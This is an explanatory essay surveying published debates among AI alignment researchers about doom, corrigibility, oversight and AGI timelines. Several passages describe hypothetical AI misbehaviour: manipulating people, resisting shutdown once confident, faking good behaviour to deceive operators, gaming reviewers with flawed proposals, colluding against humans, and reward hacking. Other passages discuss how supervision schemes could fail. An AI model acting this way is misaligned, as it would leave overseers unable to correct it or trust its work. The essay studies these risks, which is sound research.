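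Yudkowsky then distinguished several things that "AI helping with alignment" could mean. He said an AI that could hand over a textbook from the future would be powerful enough to save the world, but it would kill you. An AI that helped with literature reviews would be safe but far too weak. Clever training schemes for translating networks into human language had always been the plan, but he didn't expect them to be enough. Shah had been thinking of the training schemes, and agreed that the distinction helped. But they still disagreed about how much the schemes would achieve, so Shah concluded that this was "not in fact the crux". In his draft earlier that day, he had called the claim that narrow AI can't do better alignment research a major crux.

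Shah had the same complaint about pessimists. He said they described vividly how an AI would wipe out humanity, but not how people had built it or why its goals were so bad. Yudkowsky offered to supply details, but not to suggest any method for building a superintelligence that might work and was not already very obvious. He asked Shah to imagine a much larger version of DeepMind's MuZero, trained on video games, puzzles, robot tasks and huge amounts of text. While its developers argue about whether to let it trade stocks, it starts talking to people and trying to manipulate them. It has worked out that people affect its real-world tasks, so it plans around them, much as a system that plays Super Mario learns to plan around the monsters called Goombas. DeepMind recognises the warning sign but can only suppress the symptom, while AGI keeps getting easier for others to build.

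Shah was willing to accept most of this, but he wanted to know which wrong goal the system had and how training had produced it. Yudkowsky answered that this was like trying to predict humans from the fact that evolution selects for reproduction. He offered to invent some "weird false specifics", but Shah didn't expect invented details to change his mind much. Shah added that people could be in danger even if nobody could tell a good concrete story about it.

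The log therefore supports Yudkowsky's theory only partially. His question exposed an ambiguity, but Shah answered it with specific examples within a few hours and remained optimistic. Yudkowsky's own story became vague at the step Shah doubted. He had a sensible reason, since nobody can guess in advance what goal a training process will produce, but the same reason makes a lack of detail weak evidence against the optimists.

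### Whether good behaviour carries over

Shah asked why developers couldn't simply show an AI a wide range of situations and train it to do what people judge to be right. For instance, it might draft replies to tweets and emails for users to rate. Yudkowsky replied that this works only while the AI is too weak to fool or harm the people rating it, and that a pivotal act would be nothing like those situations. Shah thought this left no particular reason to expect the AI to behave well, but no strong reason to expect it to behave badly either. He noted that nobody would expect a robot trained to drive only blue cars to fail with red ones.

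Yudkowsky accepted that skills can carry over to very different conditions, as when humans, who evolved on the savannah, travelled into space. But he expected that an AI's abilities would carry over while its corrigibility would not.

Soares's explanation was that the same general patterns of thought help with almost every hard problem and have fairly simple mathematical descriptions, so training teaches them repeatedly. Human values, he argued, have no such description, aren't contained in the problems themselves, and are only loosely connected to training. Shah disagreed with the last two points. He argued that internet text contains a lot of information about what people value, so a system that learns to predict the text will learn much of that information, and that training on human feedback is not very far removed from human values. Soares's argument is a good reason to think that an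 AI could be capable without being aligned, but it doesn't establish how likely this is. Shah's reply also has a gap, since an AI may know what people value without caring about it.

Shah and Yudkowsky also lost a lot of time because they used the word "corrigibility" differently. Shah brought up cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a design in which the AI treats human behaviour as evidence about a goal it doesn't yet know. While it is unsure, such an AI asks questions and avoids irreversible actions. Yudkowsky objected that it does this only until it has learned enough, and then it won't let anyone shut it down. If its designers were wrong about how human behaviour reflects human goals, it will confidently pursue the wrong thing. Yudkowsky had introduced the idea of corrigibility to describe properties that would keep people alive after a mistake like that, while Shah had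 been using the word for the process by which an AI finds out what people want.

On 8 November Shah wrote that he had misunderstood Yudkowsky's position. He had thought Yudkowsky considered it inconsistent for a powerful optimiser to learn its goal from people. Both thought it was possible, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to make an AI adopt the right goal on the first attempt.

Yudkowsky's confidence puzzled Shah most. Shah usually agreed that a guarantee of safety would require solving each problem on Yudkowsky's list, but he couldn't see why leaving one unsolved meant almost certain death. An uncharitable explanation, he said, was that Yudkowsky assumed the worst would happen unless someone had an ironclad argument that it wouldn't.

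Yudkowsky compared alignment to rocketry. The forces in a rocket are so large relative to the strength of its materials that it will explode unless engineers constrain every part, and the first few usually explode anyway. People who work with forces like that get many more bad surprises than good ones. He wanted alignment researchers to correct for this in advance by becoming pessimistic enough that good surprises were as likely as bad ones. Soares suggested that the optimists would deny that alignment was obviously this kind of problem, since many things do work out easily.

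On 7 November, Shah proposed another crux. Everyone agreed that it would be fatal to fail with a superintelligence nobody could control. Shah suggested that Yudkowsky's confidence would make sense if he also believed that work on weaker AIs would reveal almost nothing about that situation. Yudkowsky answered that early failures do teach something, and gave the example of the Dartmouth project of the 1950s, which taught its organisers that AI was harder than they had hoped, but not how to build it. How much work on weaker AIs can reveal about stronger ones was probably the most useful question in the log, because researchers can check how well lessons from one generation of AI apply to the next.

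### One future or many?

In the question session *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the LessWrong user Vaniver wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to speak from a single coherent picture of the world, while his opponents often seemed to say things that were merely "not absurd". Vaniver thought Yudkowsky was describing his mainline, the detailed course of events he considered most likely. This left open whether the others had equally complete pictures but showed less of them, whether they reasoned differently, or whether Yudkowsky was only applying a narrow model with unusual confidence.

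Christiano replied in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* that he did have a complete picture, in the form of probabilities over many possible worlds. He thought it answered a much broader set of questions than Yudkowsky's, and that Yudkowsky sometimes excused the gaps in his own picture by saying the future is hard to predict. He described his method as something like imagining random samples of the future, and drawing new ones when he noticed an inconsistency. He distrusted neat stories that fit everything, even when people told them after the event.

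Shah gave a similar answer. When he said something might happen, he meant that it happened in a meaningful share of the futures he considered plausible. He worked through some of those futures in detail to check that his probabilities made sense together. Talking about a mainline sounded to him like keeping one hypothesis and throwing away the rest. He was happy to have a mainline about whether rain will make the pavement wet, but not about something as uncertain as the future of AI.

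John Wentworth defended mainlines on different grounds. Someone building a mathematical model often starts with a list of conditions, and can check that they are compatible by finding one example that meets them all. Similarly, a detailed future can show that a set of expectations about AI is compatible, even if that exact future is very unlikely. Shah agreed that this was useful but would not have called it a mainline. Vaniver retreated to a weaker claim, that a startup needs a plan in which everything works even though its founders know events won't follow the plan.

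Detail can also mislead. Shah recalled that Yudkowsky's requests for detail had led him to describe a "stupidly inefficient" version of debate, an alignment method in which AIs argue in ordinary language. He expected any real version to look different.

### A number both even and odd

Yudkowsky told Shah that any consistent, reasonable story about how an AI works leads to a less optimistic forecast than freely combining the features you would like it to have. Shah said he didn't understand why this would be true of every such story.

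Soares illustrated the danger with numbers. You can't picture every number, so you think about properties such as evenness and oddness. You may then claim to be imagining a number that is both even and odd. To defend that claim, you have to produce one number with both properties, and pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd doesn't do that. Soares thought almost nobody visibly tried to do the equivalent for hopeful AGI scenarios, and asked Shah to describe one to Yudkowsky in full.

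Vaniver called such unchecked choices free parameters. Just one too many could lead someone to believe in a 5% chance of doom when the true chance was 100%. Vaniver had once made this mistake about Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no ranked voting system can satisfy a certain short list of reasonable conditions. Vaniver didn't believe the theorem until a commenter issued a challenge to write out a complete voting rule, which made the conflict obvious.

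Shah accepted the general point but denied that it made his own forecasts too optimistic. He pointed out that freely combining the best features would give almost no chance of doom, and his estimate was much higher. He admitted that he sometimes treated features of the world as independent and multiplied their probabilities, but this can produce errors in either direction, as shown in the table, whose first and last rows use examples from the session.

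| Properties of a whole number | Estimate if independent | True share of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Even and odd | 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% | 0% |
| Even and divisible by 3 | 1/2 × 1/3 ≈ 17% | 17% |
| Even and divisible by 4 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 12.5% | 25% |

Multiplying gives too high a figure when the properties conflict and too low a figure when they go together. Vaniver replied that people usually search through many candidates for a solution, and searching makes the first kind of error worse. If each candidate has a probability *p* of working, and they are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* works is

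1 − (1 − p)^n

Someone who gives each of four numbers a 25% chance of being both even and odd, and treats those chances as independent, will be 68% confident that at least one of them is both. The same calculation gives a 65% chance that at least one of ten alignment proposals will work if each has a 10% chance. But if all ten depend on the same fact, the chance is 10%. Shah agreed that this would be a systematic error but said he didn't reason that way.

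Vaniver and Shah each gave an example from real technology. Vaniver cited plans for growing meat in factories, which seemed to assume that the vessels could be both much larger, to gain some advantages, and much smaller, to gain others. Shah cited OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota. People had expected that it would need to plan at several levels, cooperate with teammates and handle hidden information, among other things, and thought it very unlikely that one algorithm could do all this. A standard training method with a few additions was enough.

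Soares's test is good, but the argument about free parameters can't show whether two particular features conflict. Yudkowsky thought that being powerful enough for a pivotal act and being willing to accept correction were almost as incompatible as being even and being odd. If they are more like the skills that OpenAI Five learned together, he was too pessimistic. Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing how trained AIs work, so the disagreement about how to reason depends on the disagreement about AI.

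When a participant in the session asked for a detailed story in which things go well, Shah linked to one he had written a couple of years earlier. Someone objected, as Yudkowsky had in November, that the inspection tools in the story would reveal that an AI was planning to kill people but wouldn't provide a way to fix it. Shah agreed that his story didn't address this, and said that the disagreement was much more about the mechanisms underlying intelligence.

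### Style, abstractions and worldviews

Christiano told Vaniver that he and Yudkowsky differed moderately in how they thought and a great deal in how they communicated. He mentioned differences in skills, tastes and standards for a good discussion. The confusion over corrigibility fits this account well. But clearing it up did not bring Shah much closer to Yudkowsky's view of the danger, so differences in communication probably explain the length of the conversations better than they explain the disagreement.

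In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Christiano also suggested that Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that should hold in every plausible future. When someone describes a future that breaks one, Yudkowsky sees the break as the reason that future is improbable, while the other person sees it as one more detail in a scenario that is unlikely only because every detailed scenario is. Asking both sides which future they think most likely doesn't help with this. Christiano called this a guess, but it closely matches the Ngo sessions, in which Yudkowsky rejected several proposals as contradictory, like requests for dry water.

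Ngo thought, in a passage Vaniver quoted, that different attitudes to high-level abstractions had limited the 2021 debate as they had the one in 2008, when Hanson objected to abstractions that few people had tested. Ngo's sessions with Yudkowsky support this, since the two spent much of their time on whether consequentialism was precise enough to predict anything. Shah's log counts against it, because he accepted the abstraction of consequentialism and still thought Yudkowsky far too confident.

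Ngo also questioned how much Vaniver could infer from the fact that Yudkowsky's opponents seemed less coherent to him. People can seem less coherent because they know less than you, but also because you are overconfident. Ngo thought the roles were reversed when Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to forecast near-term progress in AI. Vaniver thought that case was different because Yudkowsky tended to admit that he had no special knowledge of those questions. The negotiations over bets support Ngo to some extent, since Christiano was more willing to give figures for AI revenue.

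Ngo expected further debate with Yudkowsky to run into the same obstacle. He proposed that people instead learn to think within Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to rederive its conclusions, and then look for new explanations that would lead to clearer cruxes about AI. This leaves most of the work to Yudkowsky's critics, but they could make progress without him.

Shah had already tried something similar on 7 November, when Soares asked him to explain what would remain difficult if AIs could in principle work out what people really want. Shah wrote that developers can't train an AI directly to pursue what people want, and that even if they could, it might adopt a different goal that only matched this one during training. He also said that networks are hard to inspect, that developers are racing one another, and that a fast takeoff would leave little time. Soares called this "passable", though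 it left out the danger that the first serious failure would kill everyone. Shah could therefore describe the view fairly well without believing it, but rederiving it would also require finding the assumption that makes its conclusions seem inevitable.

Wentworth later looked for that assumption in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, where he traced most of his known differences from Yudkowsky to a single belief about whether AIs will think in concepts similar to those people use. He expected that they would, but gave Yudkowsky about a 10 to 20% chance of being basically right. This disagreement is about AI, and researchers can investigate it by studying the insides of trained networks.

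## What did other written exchanges between researchers bring out?

While MIRI was releasing its logs, Yudkowsky was also arguing about when AGI would arrive. In 2020 Cotra had forecast this from "biological anchors", which use brains and evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her report gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky answered in December 2021 with an imaginary dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec predicting in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from a method whose computing needs nobody had estimated, so he thought the needs of the current method were little guide to the date. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's figure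 was useful as a soft upper bound, because once people can afford a brute-force route to AGI, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. This assumes that the brute-force route works, but Yudkowsky suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would stall at about the level he expected of GPT-4. AGI arriving early would be consistent with a soft upper bound, but Cotra had also used the figure as a rough central estimate, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later judged a date around the 2050s no longer plausible.

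### Christiano's list of disagreements

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He had tried several times to organise the case properly and given up. As in his debate with Ngo, he did not claim that alignment was impossible. He would accept as a success an AGI that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

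Christiano replied the same month with his own list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). It begins with 19 agreements, followed by 27 disagreements, most of them stated without argument. Some of the agreements might surprise readers who know him only as the leading gradualist. He too thought that an AI takeover might look like a sudden coup. He expected the world to become unrecognisable within years of AI first having a large impact, and possibly within months. He also thought that no existing plan for alignment was likely to work without a lot of revision.

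Disagreement 1 returns to Shah's proposed crux, which is how much people can learn from weaker AIs before the first critical try. That try is the first time somebody runs an AI capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Christiano agreed that people have to succeed on it, but he accused Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that they can't learn from experiments and failures beforehand. The accusation is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky had written that weaker systems would provide all sorts of information. He doubted that it would be about the right problems. For example, an AI won't fake good behavior to deceive its operators until it is capable enough to think of doing so. If that problem is typical, about half of the problems with superintelligence will first appear even later. Researchers could try to produce these later problems earlier in the laboratory, but they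 would have to foresee all the dangerous ones and find solutions that still worked when the real problems appeared.

Christiano answered that researchers can study deception in advance. Failing to solve it would be fatal, but solving it would let them study the problems it had hidden. This works only if people can still survive their mistakes for a while after solving deception. Gradual progress would give them that time, but Yudkowsky expected a sharp jump in capability to bring many problems at once, so the disagreement depends partly on takeoff speed. Christiano worried more about institutions, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment and nothing forces them to solve it before they build AGI.

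Disagreement 7 is about how much AI can help with alignment before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Christiano expected AIs to start proposing ideas, finding flaws in them and suggesting changes well before they could double the pace of AI research. He thought that by the time they could do that, they would also greatly speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky still thought the world needed a pivotal act, but Christiano denied that any single act had to be decisive. In Christiano's view, AIs could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, giving convincing demonstrations of the risk, and using up opportunities that a misaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

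Christiano conceded that this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that, at the present pace, alignment needs another twenty years of research and dangerous AI needs ten. If AI doubles the speed of both, they will take ten and five years, and dangerous AI will still come first. But the argument does undermine the idea that self-improvement must outpace alignment research. Christiano later retracted a stronger claim, made in disagreement 22, that AIs would make human work on alignment obsolete well before they needed a superhuman understanding of much of the world.

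Disagreement 19 is about checking an AI's work. Yudkowsky argued that people who understood the world well enough to foresee all of a plan's effects would not have needed an AI to find it. Christiano replied that in almost every field of research and development, verifying a result is much easier than producing it. For example, a computer can quickly confirm the factors of a number that no computer could have factored.

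Christiano's point answers the general claim well, but work is harder to check when it comes from someone who is trying to fool you. Suppose reviewers catch 99% of flawed proposals. A researcher's honest mistake will get past them one time in a hundred. An AI that wants a flawed proposal approved, and can predict what its reviewers will notice, could search through a thousand and submit one of the ten or so that would pass. Christiano hoped to train other AIs to raise compelling objections to such proposals, but Yudkowsky expected sufficiently intelligent AIs to cooperate with one another against the humans.

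### What Karnofsky and Soares agreed to disagree about

Later in 2022, Soares read drafts of Karnofsky's essays on AI risk and told him they left out a key difficulty. The two discussed it at length on Slack. Karnofsky then wrote a summary, which they revised until both were reasonably happy with it, and published it as *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023).

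They started from a shared account of what makes an AI dangerous. It must be powerful enough to disempower people, and it must pursue "convergent instrumental subgoals", such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, which are useful for almost any purpose. It must also lack a reliable habit of avoiding actions that Karnofsky would consider obviously dangerous or unintended, such as releasing a bioweapon. Both thought developers would probably get such an AI if they kept pushing for more impressive results and trained mainly on outcomes, because the AI would learn to avoid only the dangerous actions that its overseers could catch.

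Karnofsky thought developers might realistically find another way to train an AI to do original alignment research well enough, without teaching it to pursue those subgoals before it reliably avoided dangerous actions. Soares saw a deep tension between making an AI that useful and keeping it safe. He thought most people weren't seriously trying to resolve this tension, though he did not say it was impossible. Soares endorsed this description of the disagreement.

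Karnofsky made the disagreement concrete by proposing a simple training method that he considered unusually safe. Developers would train a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 to predict text until it had the raw ability to do alignment research. They would then use a small amount of reinforcement learning, perhaps ten episodes, to make it act exactly like one human researcher, Alice. Both men agreed that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe. If the method had at least a 20% chance of producing an AI that was both safe and powerful, Karnofsky would think people might get lucky with more realistic methods. At 10% or less, he would think they needed a big breakthrough.

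Soares expected the method to fail in roughly the following way.

1. The model first learns shallow facts about Alice, for example that when she finishes examining one neuron in a network, she starts on another.

2. These facts stop helping when Alice has examined all the neurons and has to decide what to do next. A model that hasn't learned how she decides might have her examine the first neuron again.

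3. To predict her better, the model has to learn what she does at such moments. She asks what she is really trying to achieve, looks for obstacles and puts herself in a position to do more. Human text is full of people doing this, so the model has plenty to learn from.

4. The model has much less reason to learn why Alice avoids terrible actions. She would not murder a colleague for research money, but neither would someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, because it would be a bad plan. Either picture of Alice predicts her behaviour well.

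5. When the model starts doing research beyond anything in its training, it notices when its methods are failing and corrects them. Nothing similar corrects its mistaken idea of what Alice would refuse to do. Reflection may also lead it to change its goals.

Karnofsky doubted two parts of this story. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to make an AI avoid egregious actions. He also thought an AI might do excellent alignment research while remaining "dumb in many ways" and not very reflective. He suspected the second doubt mattered more, because he would find it much less plausible that the AI's good habits would survive if the research did require radical reflection.

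Soares was about 85% confident in his view. Asked why, he described a game in which one player proposes a way for the AI to go wrong and the other names training data that would have prevented it. He had played both sides in his head and expected to win, but admitted that the players would struggle to agree on whose inventions were less believable. Karnofsky could imagine reaching 70% after thinking about the problem in much more detail, but he didn't trust that Soares had thought about it as well as Soares believed. His own experience of creative work also counted against Soares's view. Still, he found the argument more reasonable than others he had heard for a similar conclusion, and he had not considered this route to disaster before.

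They also discussed what evidence should change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should move towards his view if AIs trained by roughly the methods of the time became the main contributors to serious alignment papers, while still seeming silly in many ways and without killing anyone. To count, a paper had to reach the 20th percentile of quality among about a dozen existing papers and posts that he listed. Karnofsky said he would move towards Soares's view if AIs were often leading research as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but still produced no such alignment work. Soares was less optimistic that the evidence would be clear, because he considered much of the alignment work that other people admired obviously hopeless. If the two disagreed about the quality of an AI's papers, each might think events had supported his own view.

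### The two Conjecture chats

The two published Conjecture discussions also covered whether lessons from weaker AIs would apply to stronger ones. Alfour argued that researchers get poor feedback on alignment because its central concepts are abstract. He also expected "phase shifts", in which AIs start to represent knowledge in new ways and existing safety methods stop working. For instance, an AI that can take notes on the internet may store some of its knowledge outside its own network, where tools for inspecting the network won't find it.

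Christiano thought feedback was much easier to get. In the laboratory, researchers could produce reward hacking, in which an AI earns high scores in ways its designers didn't intend, and measure whether their remedies worked. If deceptive alignment turned out to be a real problem, he thought there was a better than even chance that they could study that too.

Alfour then asked how people would supervise an AI whose plans were too complicated for them. Christiano described a planning AI and a supervisor AI that share one network and see the same data. The supervisor helps people judge a sample of the planner's decisions, and training rewards the planner for decisions they judge good. Alfour thought the planner might learn to make dangerous plans that the supervisor couldn't evaluate. Christiano asked why the planner's abilities would carry over to new situations if the supervisor's didn't.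 This showed that Alfour had pictured a supervisor that knew less than the planner, and Christiano corrected him.

Clearing this up led them to a different crux. Alfour was now less concerned about a single network than about the larger system it might form with its tools and other AIs. He feared that such a system could become misaligned even if every network in it was aligned in Christiano's sense. They agreed that even an AI with only pencil and paper can think in ways that the network alone can't, and that the combination could disempower humanity without the network representing the plan. Christiano replied that supervisors should already judge how a plan would affect later systems, and that if they did this well, a planner that built something dangerous would get a low score. He suspected that Alfour was moving the problem to a later AI without explaining why the first one would make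 the mistake.

Christiano and Alfour also disagreed about how much AI investment would go into alignment. Christiano expected 5 to 50%, depending on how serious the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1 to 5% and thought funders would struggle to tell useful research from the rest.

Shah and Leahy took longer to find anything to disagree about. Leahy began by explaining why he expected a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly increase and its behaviour departs from what its developers intended. He thought humans had gone through such changes in the last 10,000 years and again in the last 150. Shah kept agreeing, and even said he expected a singularity eventually. The moderator, Akash Wasil, then asked them how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similar. Leahy said 90%, and Shah said it was less likely than not.

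Shah and Leahy traced their disagreement to coherence, meaning how consistently an AI pursues its goals. Shah thought that if an AI was about as coherent as a human when people could no longer check its decisions, they might have supervised it closely enough by then to give it roughly the right motives, and it might preserve those motives as it improved. Leahy expected the sudden change to come earlier, because he thought something as powerful as GPT-4 and as coherent as a human would already be AGI.

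Shah thought an AI would need to be coherent to take over the world, and that an incoherent system would take at least a year to become coherent. He hoped people would use the years before that to develop better oversight tools and train teams to use them. Leahy answered that Shah was assuming somebody would invent the means to solve alignment. He had a point, since Shah had described what the tools would do but not how they would work. But Leahy had not shown that the change would come before the AI was coherent, and had argued partly that nobody could rule it out.

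### Opponents who wrote one text

In April 2025 two groups published influential forecasts. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would spread through the economy gradually, like electricity or the internet. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors on *AI 2027* debated them, and in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* called the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". They expected that within two to ten years, recursive self-improvement would make Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another.

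Members of both groups nevertheless signed Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). It grew out of a workshop in July 2025 where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft from conversations with the others, who then rewrote it until they felt it represented their views.

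The statement lists eleven agreements. The most useful concern "strong AGI", defined as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it would not be one if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. They thought strong AGI would probably not come before 2029, though the *AI 2027* group only barely agreed, since its members' median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AIs should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

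Some of the other agreements are weaker than they look, because people with very different expectations can accept them. For example, both groups thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

The main remaining disagreement was about where strong AGI would come from. Narayanan and Kapoor thought nobody could build it in a laboratory because it would need long experience of the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. *AI 2027* predicted that progress would accelerate dramatically once AIs had fully automated AI research. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about something similar when they discussed Engelbart. The two sides made such similar predictions for the next few years that, like Christiano and Yudkowsky, they had trouble finding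 a test to distinguish their views. They said they were working on measurements that would show early on which forecast was coming true.

### Arguing over a book

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which drew new criticism. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics had told them their work would destroy the world, wrote that no single text united the AI safety community and that the book was the closest thing to a standard case for doom. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), found the book more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing but much less coherent.

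Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research and had once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, gave the clearest statement of a central disagreement in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He recommended their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but rejected its thesis. He was sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he argued that the world may be very different by then, because people may have lived with fairly powerful AI for years and researchers may have learned from seeing many AIs misbehave. The book's conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that these differences won't change the outcome. Shlegeris thought they would, and complained that the book contained almost no discussion of this premise.

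Shlegeris's point is close to Christiano's first disagreement with *AGI Ruin*, but Shlegeris also showed where it fits in the argument. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a reply to Collier's review of the book, found Shlegeris's point very helpful. The commenter thought the book's case might be plausible without a radical discontinuity in AI progress, but could not see how it could be certain.

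Another exchange about the book went badly. The philosopher William MacAskill posted a short critical review, and MIRI's Bensinger answered with *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MacAskill responded that Bensinger had misunderstood him on many points. For instance, Bensinger had wrongly written that MacAskill opposed government monitoring of computing power. MacAskill put the risk from AI at about 1 to 10% and wanted to try many partial remedies at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He did not see how anyone could be so sure that all such work would be insufficient without a global ban.

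Shlegeris asked Bensinger how this had happened. Bensinger had relied mostly on the short review and on an older impression of MacAskill as an optimist. MacAskill had called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important", but Bensinger thought that could be a polite way to describe a one-in-10,000 chance. Shlegeris said people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine because of Y" as "Y is a plan that guarantees safety". Bensinger accepted that he should have asked MacAskill to choose between specific claims instead of guessing his views, though he still thought the review was evasive.

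After Shlegeris explained MacAskill's position, Bensinger thought they probably agreed on most of what mattered to MIRI, including whether governments should get involved and whether a slowdown might be desirable. Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to emphasise a much stronger claim, so reviewers were entitled to respond to that claim.

Karnofsky's method would probably have caught these errors before publication, because he showed Soares his account of Soares's views and revised it until Soares endorsed it. This takes a lot of time and requires a willing opponent. Christiano could cover 27 disagreements by working alone, but he had room to argue for few of them, and Yudkowsky had no chance to correct his readings before they appeared. In a moderated chat, people can correct each other at once, as Christiano did when Alfour misunderstood the supervisor. But they can spend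 much of their two hours on points they already agree on, and Shah and Leahy might have reached their crux sooner if Wasil had asked for their probabilities at the start.

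## What has LessWrong's dialogue feature produced?

When LessWrong's team featured the first MIRI log in 2021, it said it wanted to make such conversations easier to hold and publish. Nearly two years later it released a tool for this, a type of post that a few invited people write by talking to one another. *Announcing Dialogues*, which was online by 7 October 2023, argued that it is easier to explain your views to a particular person than to a general audience. Shah had found roughly the same thing in private messages. Habryka added that many people would think a long private conversation wasn't worth their time, but might agree to one they could publish.

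### How a dialogue works

One user opens a dialogue, gives it a title and invites the others. They write in a shared editor, modelled on Google Docs, where they can see each other's replies being typed. You can start answering before your partner has finished, but the announcement includes a request to let them submit first. If you edit a partner's words, your change appears as a suggestion that they can accept or reject. Habryka recommended publishing after three or four substantial exchanges, then continuing if readers were interested.

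The dialogue feature removed much of the work that earlier formats required. MIRI's editors had to rearrange Discord messages, and Conjecture had to prepare transcripts, while a LessWrong dialogue is already a draft post. But the feature couldn't help people whose employers wouldn't let them speak.

On 16 November the team released a tool to help users find dialogue partners, described in *New LessWrong feature*. You tick the names of people you would like to talk to, and they find out only if they tick yours. The page lists the users you have upvoted most in the past 18 months, how much you agreed with them, and which topics they comment on. When two people match, they fill in a short form about topics and format, and the site opens a dialogue containing their answers. Many of the suggested topics came from a poll in which readers voted on the disagreements they most wanted to see debated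 and gave their own opinions.

The Effective Altruism Forum adopted dialogues the same month, in time for a week of debate about charitable donations. It warned in *New Forum feature* that it might remove dialogues if few people used them.

### Four, thirteen or forty years

*AI Timelines*, the most substantial dialogue on AI forecasting, came a month after the launch. It records three hours of written discussion between Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Habryka, who moderated, asked when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could do fully remotely in 2023. Kokotajlo's median estimate was four years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

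Kokotajlo and Cotra both used models like the one in Cotra's 2020 report, which treat better algorithms as a reduction in the computing power needed and are used to estimate when somebody will be able to afford it. Kokotajlo's estimate of the computing power needed was lower by a few factors of ten. He gave less weight to comparisons with the human brain, and he thought developers could train an AI mostly on short tasks and add a relatively small number of long ones.

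Cotra agreed with much of this, but expected more difficulty in turning impressive systems into useful ones. She was surprised by how few good products companies had built on language models, and thought the products of 2023 were roughly what she had pictured for 2021. Kokotajlo conceded that he had been wrong to assume at least one laboratory would eagerly take the fastest route to AGI. He thought this added a few years at most, because laboratories could use an unpolished AI engineer internally long before the public could.

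They disagreed about how to allow for such delays. Kokotajlo thought the other two wanted to multiply their forecasts, while he would add about three years. He argued that people underestimate how long things take when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. For example, nobody halves the slope of a graph of chip performance to allow for the unexpected. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, so for his own shortest scenario he had doubled the wait and arrived at 2027.

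Much also depended on how capable AI would be by the time money ran short. For a few years, companies could train larger models just by spending more. After that they would need new data centres and chip factories, which would slow them down. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI could replace remote workers by the time a training run cost tens of billions of dollars, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Cotra expected training runs to reach that cost within three or four years. She remarked that the difference between 25% and 50% was "literally one bit of evidence", which people can easily pick up somewhere but find hard to argue about.

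Kokotajlo believed OpenAI's research could go about ten times faster with AI engineers that worked at ten times human speed. Habryka asked how this would help if progress came mainly from more computing power. Kokotajlo answered that about half of progress came from better algorithms and that he could see many improvements still to make, but he was hesitant to describe them. He also suggested that somebody without secrecy concerns should sketch how a laboratory might build AGI by 2030. The dialogue therefore leaves out some of the evidence behind his forecast, which was the shortest.

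### Why Erdil's forecast was so much longer

Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think this kind of model had captured all or most of what mattered. If he had been sure that it had, he would have more or less agreed with Cotra. If the model was wrong in some important way, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected it to take much longer.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the chance of transformative AI within 40 years is 80% if the model is right and 20% if it is wrong. Someone who gives each case equal weight would put the overall chance at 50%, making their median 40 years. They could therefore accept nearly all of Cotra's reasoning about computing power and still have a median about three times as far away as hers.

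Cotra thought Erdil should give the model more weight, because forecasters who looked at computing power had done better than those who didn't, and she gave Moravec's 1988 forecast as an example. Erdil wasn't impressed, because if AGI came in 2037, near Cotra's median, it would have taken 49 years instead of the 22 Moravec predicted.

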